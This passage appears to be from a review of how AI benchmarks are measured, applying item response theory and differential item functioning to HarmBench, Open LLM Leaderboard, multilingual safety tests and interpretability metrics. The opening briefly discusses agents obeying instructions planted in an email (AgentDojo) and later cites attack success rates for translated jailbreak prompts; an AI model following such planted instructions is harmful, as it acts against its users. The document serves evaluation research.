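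Researchers could test the most obvious explanation, the difference in scorers, by grading the stored AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge and the HarmBench answers with AdvBench's text matching, then repeating the factor analysis. If AdvBench joined the refusal group, the scorer would have created much of the apparent difference. If it stayed with Health-ORSC, the prompts would be the likelier cause. Human labels on a sample of the answers would show which scorer to trust.

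For agents, an experiment could test the same models with the same tools and the same harmful action, varying only whether the user or a planted email asks for it. If a model refused the user but obeyed the email, that would show that AgentHarm and AgentDojo measure different weaknesses. The existing comparison can't show this, because the two benchmarks also differ in tasks, tools and scoring.

None of these experiments would show which ranking matters outside the laboratory. Researchers would need records of how the models behave in use, such as how often they comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or follow instructions hidden in a document. If AgentHarm predicted compliance with harmful requests and AgentDojo predicted how often models follow hidden instructions, both rankings would be useful even if they were exact opposites. If a benchmark predicted none of these behaviors,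 there would be little reason to think it measures safety, even if it agreed closely with other benchmarks that share its label.

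## HarmBench tested across model developers

A single benchmark can mix several traits under one label. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit of HarmBench published in October 2026, Christopher Stewart, Preston Botter and colleagues tested whether the benchmark's score reflects just one. They call the candidate trait "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline dangerous or forbidden requests. If only this trait affects the answers, one trait should be enough to predict which models pass which prompts. Two models with the same level of it should also be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever built them.

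The data come from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford that releases the score of every answer. The audit covers 81 models, the newest from November 2025. Two judge models grade each answer on a five-point rubric, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave the top mark. They could use 398 of the 400 prompts: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 contextual requests that embed the harm in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

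### Three saturated datasets

HELM Safety includes three other datasets that seem to target the same trait as HarmBench: SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful prompts in XSTest, which also contains harmless ones. Their average pass rates are between 92% and 94%, compared with 67% for HarmBench. Psychometricians would call these three datasets saturated, because almost every model passes almost every item.

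Saturation leaves little variance to analyse. The variance of a pass-or-fail answer is P(1 − P), where P is the pass rate, so it falls from 0.22 at a pass rate of 67% to 0.07 at 93%. Most models also score so close together that a few prompts determine their order. The three saturated datasets may still separate models weaker than those on the leaderboard. Among leaderboard models, however, HarmBench accounts for most of the differences in refusal that enter HELM Safety's overall average, so any mixture of traits in HarmBench also affects the overall ranking.

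### One trait, three or seven

To count the traits, Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted several IRT models to the rest and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. They did this for five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the IRT model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a typical probability (the geometric mean of p).

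| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, all prompts equally discriminating | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, with a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits, found without labels | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits: HarmBench's own harm categories | 0.255 | 77% |

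The 0.470 almost certainly comes from a failed fit. The two-parameter model includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so it should fit the answers it was trained on at least as well. The published AIC values, which combine fit with a penalty for extra parameters, imply that it fit them much worse, with a log-loss of about 0.47, compared with 0.31 for the equal-discrimination model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the same problem in their most complex IRT models and concluded that the optimisation had failed. Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would therefore overstate the case against a single trait.

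Stewart and colleagues use the best one-trait result, a log-loss of 0.322, as their main comparison. Using three traits lowers the log-loss by 0.064 on average, and by at least 0.060 in every split. The improvement also holds in a simpler version that treats all prompts as equally discriminating, where moving from one trait to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. Extra parameters alone would not produce this improvement, because they tend to make predictions of hidden answers worse.

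The results do not establish the number of traits. The seven-trait model beat the three-trait model by only 0.003, half the standard deviation between splits, and Stewart and colleagues prefer three traits because that model is simpler. The unlabelled models are even less useful for settling the number. They could in principle have found the three-trait solution, but they matched even the answers they were fitted to less well, so they too probably stopped short of their best fit.

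Copyright seems to account for most of the separation. The direct and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates at only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. Without the copyright prompts, a second trait still helped in all five splits, but it lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. The scoring may also contribute, since Zhang's 12 versions of a judge's instructions produced the most disagreement on copyright.

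Zhang and colleagues, who tested harmful prompts in ten languages, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that refusal is mainly one trait. They compared eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation in the answers each successive dimension captures. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second on their main dataset and 3.31 times on another, both above their threshold of 3. A ratio above 3 shows that one trait dominates, but it doesn't show that one trait is enough to explain the answers. Two equally weighted traits with a correlation of r have eigenvalues in the ratio (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 8.3 when r is 0.785. By a rough calculation that ignores noise, HarmBench's three traits would give a ratio of about 4 and also pass. The two studies may therefore disagree less about the models than about how much departure from one trait to tolerate.

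### Prompts that seem to favour one developer

The second test compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. These were the only two developers with at least eight models in the pool. Stewart and colleagues grouped the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and applied the Mantel-Haenszel method to each prompt.

The two cut-offs came from 5,000 simulated sets of answers without differential item functioning (DIF). About 5% of prompts without DIF should exceed the looser cut-off by chance, while the stricter cut-off should produce any false alarms in only 5% of simulations.

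| Models matched on | Prompts | Above the looser cut-off | Expected by chance | Above the strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal | 398 | 94 | 20 | 13 |
| Refusal of direct requests | 199 | 27 | 10 | 0 |
| Refusal of contextual requests | 99 | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| Refusal of copyright requests | 100 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

When models are matched on overall refusal, 13 prompts appear to favour one developer. When they are matched on the relevant trait instead, one prompt does. A check with logistic regression found 17 such prompts when matching on overall refusal and two when matching on the relevant trait.

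A trait missing from the analysis can look like DIF. Suppose a benchmark has 300 ordinary harmful prompts and 100 copyright prompts, and two models refuse them at these rates.

| | Ordinary prompts | Copyright prompts | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 270 + 50 = 320 |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 240 + 80 = 320 |

A and B have equal totals, so an analyst who matches models on overall refusal will treat them as equally able. But on a typical copyright prompt, B has an 80% chance of passing and A has a 50% chance. If other models from the two developers follow the same pattern, every copyright prompt will seem biased against A's developer, and the ordinary prompts will seem to favour it. None of the prompts is unfair. A model from either developer with B's level of copyright refusal would pass 80% of the copyright prompts, and matching on copyright refusal would remove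 the apparent bias.

The audit's results fit this explanation but don't prove it, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated each narrower trait from the same prompts they then tested. If one developer had trained its models specifically on hacking requests, those models would score higher for refusing them, and the matching would hide the difference. Some of the pattern also remains after matching. Across the three kinds of request, 50 prompts still exceed the looser cut-off, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Matching on HarmBench's seven harm categories leaves two flags at the strict cut-off, both for cybercrime prompts.

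Some of the original 13 may have a more mundane explanation. The audit's main IRT model was the two-parameter model. If the overall ability estimates and the simulated answers came from its failed one-trait fit, the matching and the cut-offs were less accurate than they should have been.

The comparison of closed and open-weight models shows that DIF is distinct from a difference in average scores. The 48 closed models passed 78% of the prompts and the 33 open-weight models passed 51%, yet no prompt exceeded the strict cut-off for DIF under any form of matching.

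### The order of OpenAI and Anthropic

On average, Anthropic's models passed 88.9% of the HarmBench prompts and OpenAI's passed 86.6%, a gap of 2.3 points, or about nine prompts. The 13 flagged prompts could account for the whole gap only if every one of them put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, by about 70 points on average. The published tables count the flagged prompts without showing which developer each one favours. If some favour OpenAI, they would offset part of the effect of the others.

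The mixture of prompts could more easily change the order. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a lead of about 9 points on them would produce the entire gap if the developers scored the same on everything else. A company that wanted a model to refuse help with weapons or fraud would then have no reason to prefer Anthropic's. The audit doesn't break down the two developers' averages by type of request, so it is unclear whether copyright requests explain the gap. Separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright requests would resolve this without an IRT model.

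Both averages include older models, so neither describes a developer's current products. OpenAI's includes three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's goes back to Claude 3 Haiku. A buyer choosing between two models would need each model's score on the relevant prompts and a paired test of the difference.

### Few models and many prompts

The strongest objection to using psychometrics on AI is that there are too few models for the number of test items. Human tests usually have far more test-takers than items, but the HarmBench audit has almost five times as many prompts as models. Fitting the one-trait version of the two-parameter model requires estimating 796 item parameters, with only 81 answers as direct evidence for each prompt.

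Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that if a prompt happens to divide the models perfectly, with all the safer ones passing and all the others failing, a steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination estimate grows without limit. Such splits are common when there are few models. In their split-half check, the most discriminating HarmBench prompts kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination, and adding statistical priors raised this to 76%.

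DIF tests have even less data. At the average pass rates, a typical HarmBench prompt has about three failures among OpenAI's models and one among Anthropic's, spread over three ability bands. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the Mantel-Haenszel calculation gave no result for about 32% of the combinations of prompt and language because too many cells were empty or nearly empty.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of estimating the parameters of item response theory (IRT) models across 18,000 conditions. They simulated answers under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable item parameters and even unreliable rankings when there were few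 language models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

This finding is directly relevant to the HarmBench audit, which used variational inference, one of the faster methods, with 81 models. Zhang and colleagues also used variational inference. Another of the four methods, which uses a neural network, resembles the one that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

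Stewart and colleagues refitted their main IRT models from 20 random starting points and got nearly identical predictions each time. This rules out an unlucky starting point, but all 20 fits could still share a bias. The case for more than one trait is still fairly secure, because it rests on predictions and on a separate eigenvalue check that doesn't use an IRT model, but the flags on individual prompts are much less secure.

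### Related models

Standard methods also assume that test-takers are independent, and AI models often are not. Anthropic's 11 entries in the audit include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning. A standard formula shows how much information relatives add. If n models come in groups of m, and relatives correlate at ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

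independent models. Zhang and colleagues had 61 configurations of 16 base models, or 3.8 per group, and the safety estimates within a group correlated at 0.997. The formula gives 16. Refitting their IRT model to one configuration of each base model accordingly gave almost the same ranking, which shows that the other 45 had added very little.

The correlation that matters in a DIF test is the one that remains between models after matching them on ability. If it were only 0.2 within each developer, OpenAI's 21 models would provide about as much information as four independent models, and so would Anthropic's 11. The simulated cut-offs assume that models are independent once their ability is known, so they are probably too low. Stewart and colleagues accept that shared training may have inflated the number of flags.

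Closely related models can also make an IRT model look better than it is. When the hidden answers are chosen at random, the IRT model has already been fitted to other answers from the same models and their close relatives. In that test, Zhang and colleagues' IRT model had an AUC of 0.939 for telling safe answers from unsafe ones, better than any simpler method they tried. When they hid every answer from one developer's models, its AUC fell to 0.834, below the 0.863 they got from a table of how often other models had answered each prompt safely in each language. The HarmBench audit did not include a test that hid all of a developer's models.

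Botter, a co-author of the audit, describes eight open problems of this kind in a separate 2026 article, *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems*. Stewart and colleagues cite three of them as reasons for the audit's limited methods. They used only pass-or-fail scores because using all five rubric levels would have meant estimating more parameters from the same small group of related models. They also didn't fit separate item parameters for each developer, since nobody has established that anchor items and margins of error can be trusted with groups this small. They note that the simpler methods have these problems too.

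### Abilities that do not follow a normal curve

Most IRT software assumes that ability is normally distributed. The HarmBench models may well form two clusters, given the 27-point gap between closed and open ones. The assumption often fails for people. In *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, Lee (2026) fitted IRT models to 504 sets of mostly psychological and educational data, with and without the assumption. In more than half of the datasets, the two estimates of the share of people below some level of the trait differed by at least 10 percentage points.

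Non-normality is therefore a weak reason to reject psychometrics for AI in particular. Lee recommends refitting with a flexible distribution and reporting which results change. That is harder with AI models because samples of them are usually smaller than Lee's datasets, which each had at least 500 respondents. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) presents a method for measuring several traits at once without assuming a normal distribution, but its simulations used 2,000 respondents.

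Another approach is to get more information from each model, although this cannot make related models independent. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines pass-or-fail answers with probabilities, and its simulations include groups as small as 25. But the simulations assume that both kinds of response reflect the same ability and the same item parameters. This is doubtful for at least some benchmarks, since Yi-1.5-9B ranked first of three models on TruthfulQA by its written answers and last by its probabilities.

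## Capability benchmarks tested across model families and languages

The HarmBench audit looked for DIF by comparing just 21 models from one developer with 11 from another. Capability benchmarks allow much larger comparisons. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran thousands of open-weight models through the same tests for its Open LLM Leaderboard and released their answers to individual questions, whereas the safety datasets described so far cover at most 192 models. Capability questions are also easier to analyse because most have an answer key. If one family of models does unexpectedly badly on such a question, the reason can't be a judge's bias against its style.

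### Near ties scored on low-DIF questions

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang tested whether a lead of at most one percentage point survives a change in the mix of questions. For each of five benchmarks, they sorted between 1,823 and 5,000 models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They then split the accounts that uploaded the models into two halves, so that near-identical models from the same account never appeared in both.

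The method has four steps.

1. Using only the models in the first half, estimate how much each question favours each family among models of equal ability. The log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of an ability term, the easiness of the question and a family effect δ.
2. Measure each question's DIF as the largest family effect minus the smallest. If δ is +0.6 for Qwen, −0.5 for Gemma and somewhere in between for the rest, the DIF is 1.1.
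3. Keep the half of the questions with the least DIF, choosing them separately within each subject and difficulty band, and weight them so that every subject and band counts as much as before.
4. Score the models in the second half on these questions, and count how many near-tied pairs from different families change order. Then swap the two halves and repeat.

Any test half as long would reverse the order of some nearly tied models by chance, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random question sets of the same length, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. In the table, BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks. In HellaSwag, models choose how a short description continues, and in WinoGrande, they choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence.

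| Benchmark | Questions | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions (median) | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 5,761 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

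The overall rankings changed little. Kendall's tau between rankings on the full benchmark and on the low-DIF questions ranged from .900 to .948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. On MMLU-Pro, however, the reversal rate among pairs separated by at most one point was close to the 50% expected by chance, so a lead that small is almost no help in predicting which model leads on the low-DIF questions.

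A significance test would not have detected this. In a paired test on 12,032 questions, a one-point lead is significant as long as one model is right and the other wrong on fewer than about 31% of the questions. Some of the leads that reversed may therefore have been statistically significant. The test estimates whether the order would hold on another random draw of similar questions, but low-DIF questions are not a random draw.

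Zheng and Yang acknowledge that the new order is not necessarily fairer. If Qwen's developers had trained it heavily on a certain kind of algebra, those questions would show DIF in Qwen's favour, and dropping them would discard a real skill. The ability term has between 8 and 128 dimensions so that it can absorb such differences. But in five of the ten fits, the largest number of dimensions tried gave the best predictions, so the term probably misses some differences in skill. Zheng and Yang also tried replacing low-DIF questions with others that required a similar mix of skills. Under a fairly strict definition of "similar", replacements existed for less than 0.3% of the scoring weight on MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU. The data are therefore not enough to distinguish unfair questions from uneven skills.

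### Pairs from the same family

If a question favours Llama models, it should favour all of them about equally, so removing it should not reorder two Llama models. Zheng and Yang added a check based on this reasoning after their main analysis. They repeated the count for near-tied pairs of models from the same family but different accounts.

On the four benchmarks with an excess, the low-DIF questions also reversed these pairs more often than random questions did, by 10.2 to 10.5 points. Part of the main result therefore has nothing to do with differences between families. The low-DIF questions probably also differ from the rest in the skills they require. On MMLU-Pro, low-DIF questions reversed 27.0% of same-family pairs and random questions 16.4%, so the part specific to families is

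(47.1 − 27.0) − (18.5 − 16.4) = 18.0 points.

The corresponding figures are 13.9 points on MMLU, 9.3 on HellaSwag and 6.7 on BBH, or between two-fifths and two-thirds of the total excess.

Those sizes depend on the statistical method. When Zheng and Yang estimated ability with a standard multidimensional IRT model instead of their faster approximation, the total excess fell to 23.1 points on MMLU-Pro, 12.0 on HellaSwag, 9.2 on MMLU and 7.5 on BBH. The MMLU and BBH totals are smaller than the same-family excess alone under the faster method. Zheng and Yang did not repeat the same-family check with the standard model, so the evidence for a family effect on rankings is weaker for these two benchmarks than it appears from the main table.

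No family gained consistently from the low-DIF questions. For the same Gemma models, these questions raised the average by 2.0 points on MMLU, enough to overturn many near ties, but lowered it by 0.5 on HellaSwag. Llama lost 1.5 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.1 on WinoGrande. One would expect this pattern if each family's training happened to suit some questions and not others. Because the effect varies by benchmark, adding a fixed correction for each family cannot repair a leaderboard. Zheng and Yang looked for a common theme by having two language models label 500 questions for features such as negation or spatial reasoning, but no feature was reliably more common among the high-DIF questions.

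WinoGrande is an exception because its questions do have DIF. The questions with the most DIF in one half of the accounts overlapped with those in the other half about twice as much as chance would predict, as strong a match as on any other benchmark. Yet dropping the questions with the most DIF reversed no more near ties than dropping random questions did. A benchmark can contain stable DIF that has no detectable effect on the ranking, either because the advantages cancel out or because the test is so short that noise hides them.

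### Family DIF on MMLU

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the older Mantel-Haenszel method to look for differential item functioning (DIF) between model families. They sorted 1,000 open-weight models into ten ability bands and compared three families with Llama. By the ETS standard, DIF was moderate or large on 44.9% of MMLU's questions for Solar, 42.9% for Mixtral and 30.2% for Yi.

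These rates are high, but matching on a single ability score probably inflates them, as it may have on HarmBench. Science, technology and maths questions make up only 22% of MMLU, so the score mostly reflects other subjects. The share of flagged questions was 7.2 to 7.5 percentage points higher in the science subjects. But matching on a single score can explain only part of the DIF, because Paquin and Jain estimate that science ability and ability in other subjects correlate at 0.965.

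The audit did not test whether the flagged questions change the ranking, but it did measure how well the total score selects models for science. Of the 50 best models by total score, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best on the science questions. The figure was 14.4% for random sets of the same number of questions and 22.4% for random groups of 19 subjects. The total score therefore selects models for science about as well as it does for a random group of 19 subjects.

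Paquin and Jain also found seven pairs of duplicate models whose total scores agreed to within 0.1 points, yet the two copies were ranked up to 11 places apart overall and up to 23 places apart in science. When a leaderboard is crowded with near-identical models, tiny score differences produce large changes in rank. The 1,000 entries came from only 50 combinations of base family and size, so even this dataset contains far less independent information than its size suggests.

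### A general factor behind six benchmarks

Zheng and Yang held the benchmark fixed and changed its questions. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, instead asked what six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard have in common, using more than 4,000 models. They compared six possible structures and preferred a bifactor model, in which the response to a question depends on a general ability g and a separate ability s for the benchmark it belongs to:

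response = λ₁g + λ₂s + error.

A more flexible version, in which the separate abilities could correlate, had a slightly better RMSEA (.04 against .05) but was much worse at predicting held-out answers (AUC of .77 against .95). Selecting by the usual fit indices alone would have led to the wrong structure. Flexible structures also fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is weak evidence that the benchmark labels are right. Because the analysis pools all the models, it can't show whether the structure is the same in every family.

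The rankings of the models by g and by leaderboard average had a Kendall's tau of .66, so about one pair of models in six changed order. Only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% remained in the top tenth. Hardy and colleagues conclude that noise strongly affects the top positions.

Some of that movement probably reflects real skills rather than noise, because ranking by g ignores anything specific to one benchmark. For example, models set up to use a chat format scored far higher on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and slightly lower on g. Someone choosing an assistant would want that skill to count. The two rankings partly measure different things, as with open and disguised harmful requests.

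Differences between model families in DIF studies may also reflect differences between the accounts that submitted the models. Hardy and colleagues found that the submitting account explained 8.6% of the variance in scores, while the model's architecture explained 4.2%. Accounts differ in their training data, computing power and tuning methods. A question that seems to favour Llama may therefore favour the way certain people fine-tune Llama models.

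### The same questions in other languages

Translating a benchmark changes the language while keeping the questions the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested about 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 questions in seven languages. After adjusting for how much harder each language was overall, they found significant DIF relative to English in 48.3% of the MGSM problems they tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions. On MMLU, the rate ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili.

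The average change in difficulty was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. A logit is a unit of log-odds, so the same shift changes the chance of a correct answer by different amounts depending on the starting chance. The table shows how that chance falls when a question becomes harder by each amount. The last column uses the average for Swahili on MMLU.

| Chance in English | 1.14 logits harder | 1.50 logits harder | 2.67 logits harder |
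|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| 80% | 56% | 47% | 22% |
| 95% | 86% | 81% | 57% |

These averages use absolute differences, so they count questions that became easier in translation as well as those that became harder. Estimation error also inflates them. The number of significant results may be too high as well, because the test treats the models as independent. Dhar and colleagues drew their models from a leaderboard where, as Hardy and colleagues point out, many entries are variants of a few base models.

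None of this shows that model rankings change between languages, since a shift that is the same for every model leaves their order unchanged. Dhar and colleagues had the scores to test whether particular models changed places, but did not do so. They did group languages by how similar their model rankings were. On MGSM, the European languages formed a tight group, while Telugu and Swahili were furthest from the rest, which suggests that model rankings in those two languages differ at least somewhat from those in the others.

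The discrimination of an MGSM problem in one language was almost unrelated to its discrimination in another, with an average correlation of 0.10. Random error can't fully explain this, because estimates from two separate halves of the models correlated at 0.61 within a language. The correlation across languages is probably low because the translated problems measure reading ability in that language as well as maths. When a benchmark measures two skills, a change in how much each one counts can reverse a ranking.

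### Translation faults and real differences in skill

Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the questions that show differential item functioning (DIF), but that would help only if the translation is at fault. Even a perfect translation into Swahili may add more difficulty to a long word problem than to a short equation, because a model with poor Swahili has more text to misread. The adjustment for overall difficulty removes the average effect of poor Swahili but not the variation in that effect between questions.

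The DIF rates by subject are inconclusive. Science and technology questions had the highest rate on MMLU (45.1%) and humanities questions the lowest (23.5%), although one might expect culture-bound questions to have the highest. Yet the difficulty ranking of science and medical questions was more consistent across languages than the rankings in other subjects. These findings could both hold if most models answer the humanities questions correctly in every language, because a shift in difficulty is hard to detect when nearly every model gets a question right.

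Translating the Swahili version back into English and giving it to the same models could separate the two causes. If the problem is still unusually hard, the first translation changed it. If it becomes easy again, the models' Swahili is the likelier cause. Having human readers check the translation is slower but more reliable, since the second translation can introduce its own errors. Zhang and colleagues found that a measure of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in DIF among their harmful prompts, even though severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases.

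### Safety rankings in several languages

Zhang and colleagues have also published what may be the best item-level safety data for this purpose. When they repeated the study on a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English. But their configurations come from only 16 base models, far fewer than in the capability studies. Other datasets are smaller still. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes tests of only two models in ten languages, with people checking the judge's labels.

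Average scores already show one probable rank reversal. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored 14 models on harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, with 1 meaning that a model refused every prompt. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.56. Across all four languages, they scored 0.53 and 0.57. English prompts were a quarter of the total, so excluding them leaves about 0.49 for Gemini and 0.57 for GPT-4o. Each gap is about three standard errors on cautious assumptions. The pair stands out partly because Gemini's score fell more than any other model's, so a new test would probably find a smaller change. The same judge model scored every language, and its strictness may have varied by language in a way that affected one model more than the other.

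A change of language can also increase different kinds of error in different models. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Another model refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Which model's score falls more outside English depends on how a benchmark weights the two kinds of error.

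Adapting prompts to a local culture also has mixed effects. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that on HarmBench, attacks using culturally adapted prompts succeeded less often than plain translations against five of seven leading models, but more often against Apertus-8B.

### Applying the capability results to safety tests

Rankings of nearly tied models should also be sensitive in safety benchmarks, because a small shift in one family's scores can reverse a small lead whatever the questions measure. Comparing the result with random sets of the same length is just as useful for safety prompts, but it needs a long benchmark. Random halves of WinoGrande's 1,267 questions already reversed about a third of near ties. HarmBench has 400 prompts, so noise would probably reverse even more and make an effect of DIF hard to detect.

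The stability of the overall rankings may not carry over to safety benchmarks. The open models on capability leaderboards range from very weak to strong, so most pairs are far apart and only a small share are near ties. On a saturated safety benchmark, where almost every model passes more than 90% of the prompts, near ties could make up a large share. The reversal rates, from 30.9% to 47.1%, come from particular benchmarks and open models, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for refusals, where a judge's errors can also cause DIF.

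A model that misunderstands a maths problem usually gets it wrong, but one that misunderstands a harmful request may give a useless answer that counts as safe. Poor comprehension of a language such as Bengali could therefore raise a model's safety score in that language. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok, which had looked safer outside English, and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases. Correcting for these cases changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one point, and Grok remained 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in the languages with little training data.

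## Rankings of interpretability methods

Researchers also rank the methods they use to study the inside of a model, and these rankings can reverse for similar reasons. An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, by how much it contributed to the model's output. Circuit discovery looks for a small set of internal connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a question has an answer, from the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder splits that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

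In rankings of interpretability methods, the methods correspond to the models in a benchmark, and the metrics that score them to the items. The regime is the model, task and dataset under study, plus the metrics' settings. Most of the metrics below are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does.

Two sensible metrics of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanations. In a hypothetical example, a model assigns a 95% probability that the review "not bad, quite charming" is positive. One attribution method identifies "charming" as the decisive word, and another identifies "not".

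| Word picked | Probability if only this word remains | Probability if only this word is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "charming" | 90% | 75% |
| "not" | 50% | 40% |

"Charming" ranks first if we test whether a word is enough on its own, because the probability barely falls when only that word is kept. If we instead test how much the prediction depends on the word, "not" ranks first, since removing it lowers the probability by 55 points and removing "charming" lowers it by 20. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common metrics, including these two, can rank explanations in opposite orders. They argue that neither metric is necessarily wrong, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model. The intended use can narrow the choice. American lenders, for example,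 must state their main reasons for refusing credit, and Shanklin and colleagues find that this duty justifies some of the choices behind a metric but not all.

### Attribution methods

To test a heatmap of important pixels, researchers usually replace those pixels and measure how much the model's performance drops. Two large comparisons from 2024 had conflicting findings on how stable the resulting rankings of heatmap methods are.

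Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the Meta-Rank benchmark in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They ranked eight attribution methods in 26 combinations of image dataset, model and removal order (most or least important pixels first), and counted a Spearman correlation above 0.8 as strong. Rankings from two models correlated strongly in 2 of 18 comparisons, those from two datasets in 5 of 18, and those from the two removal orders in none of 9. Rankings hardly changed between later stages of the same training run. The threshold is fairly demanding, since one method dropping from first place to fifth lowers the correlation to 0.76 even if the other seven keep their order.

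In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods on 20 metrics and found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and model architectures. They pooled results over several models and datasets before ranking, which may have averaged out some of the variation that Duan and colleagues saw. Rankings changed much more between metrics. The table shows the image rankings of two related methods on four of the 11 faithfulness metrics.

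| Method | ROAD | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 1st | 1st | 1st | 17th |
| LRP | 16th | 14th | 15th | 1st |

Either method could have been called the best of the 17 by a researcher who used only the metric that favored it. Part of the contrast may arise because LRP Attention works only on transformers, one of the three architectures in the image tests, whereas LRP's rank covers all three. The other two attention-based methods also ranked poorly on sufficiency, at 14th and 15th, so explanations of transformers may score low on that metric in general.

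Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) later tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images in *Back to the Baseline*. They found that a single metric's ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on whether they replaced the removed pixels with zeros, averages or noise. They also proved that the best method depends on the replacement even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. A method that multiplies weight by value is therefore right when pixels are set to zero, while a method that looks only at the weight is right when noise is added.

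Adding pixels to a blank image gave steadier rankings than removing them from a full image. But Picard and colleagues found that when pixels were added, 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the stability is weak evidence of accuracy.

### How to score a circuit

Circuit research has the same difficulty as work with pixels, because isolating a circuit means replacing the signals from the rest of the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduces the model's answers.

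Geng and colleagues used 14 tasks. Four involve small language models such as GPT-2 small, for which researchers had already published a circuit. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small artificial models with known mechanisms. They scored every circuit in two ways.

1. For faithfulness, they ran the circuit on 100 prompts, replaced the signals on all other connections, and compared the circuit's answer probabilities with those of the intact model. The replacements were signals from another prompt (resampling), average signals (mean) or zeros.
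2. For behaviour, they ran it on 100 different prompts, always with resampling, and counted how often it gave the same answer as the intact model. On one task, Greater-Than, they counted correct answers instead.

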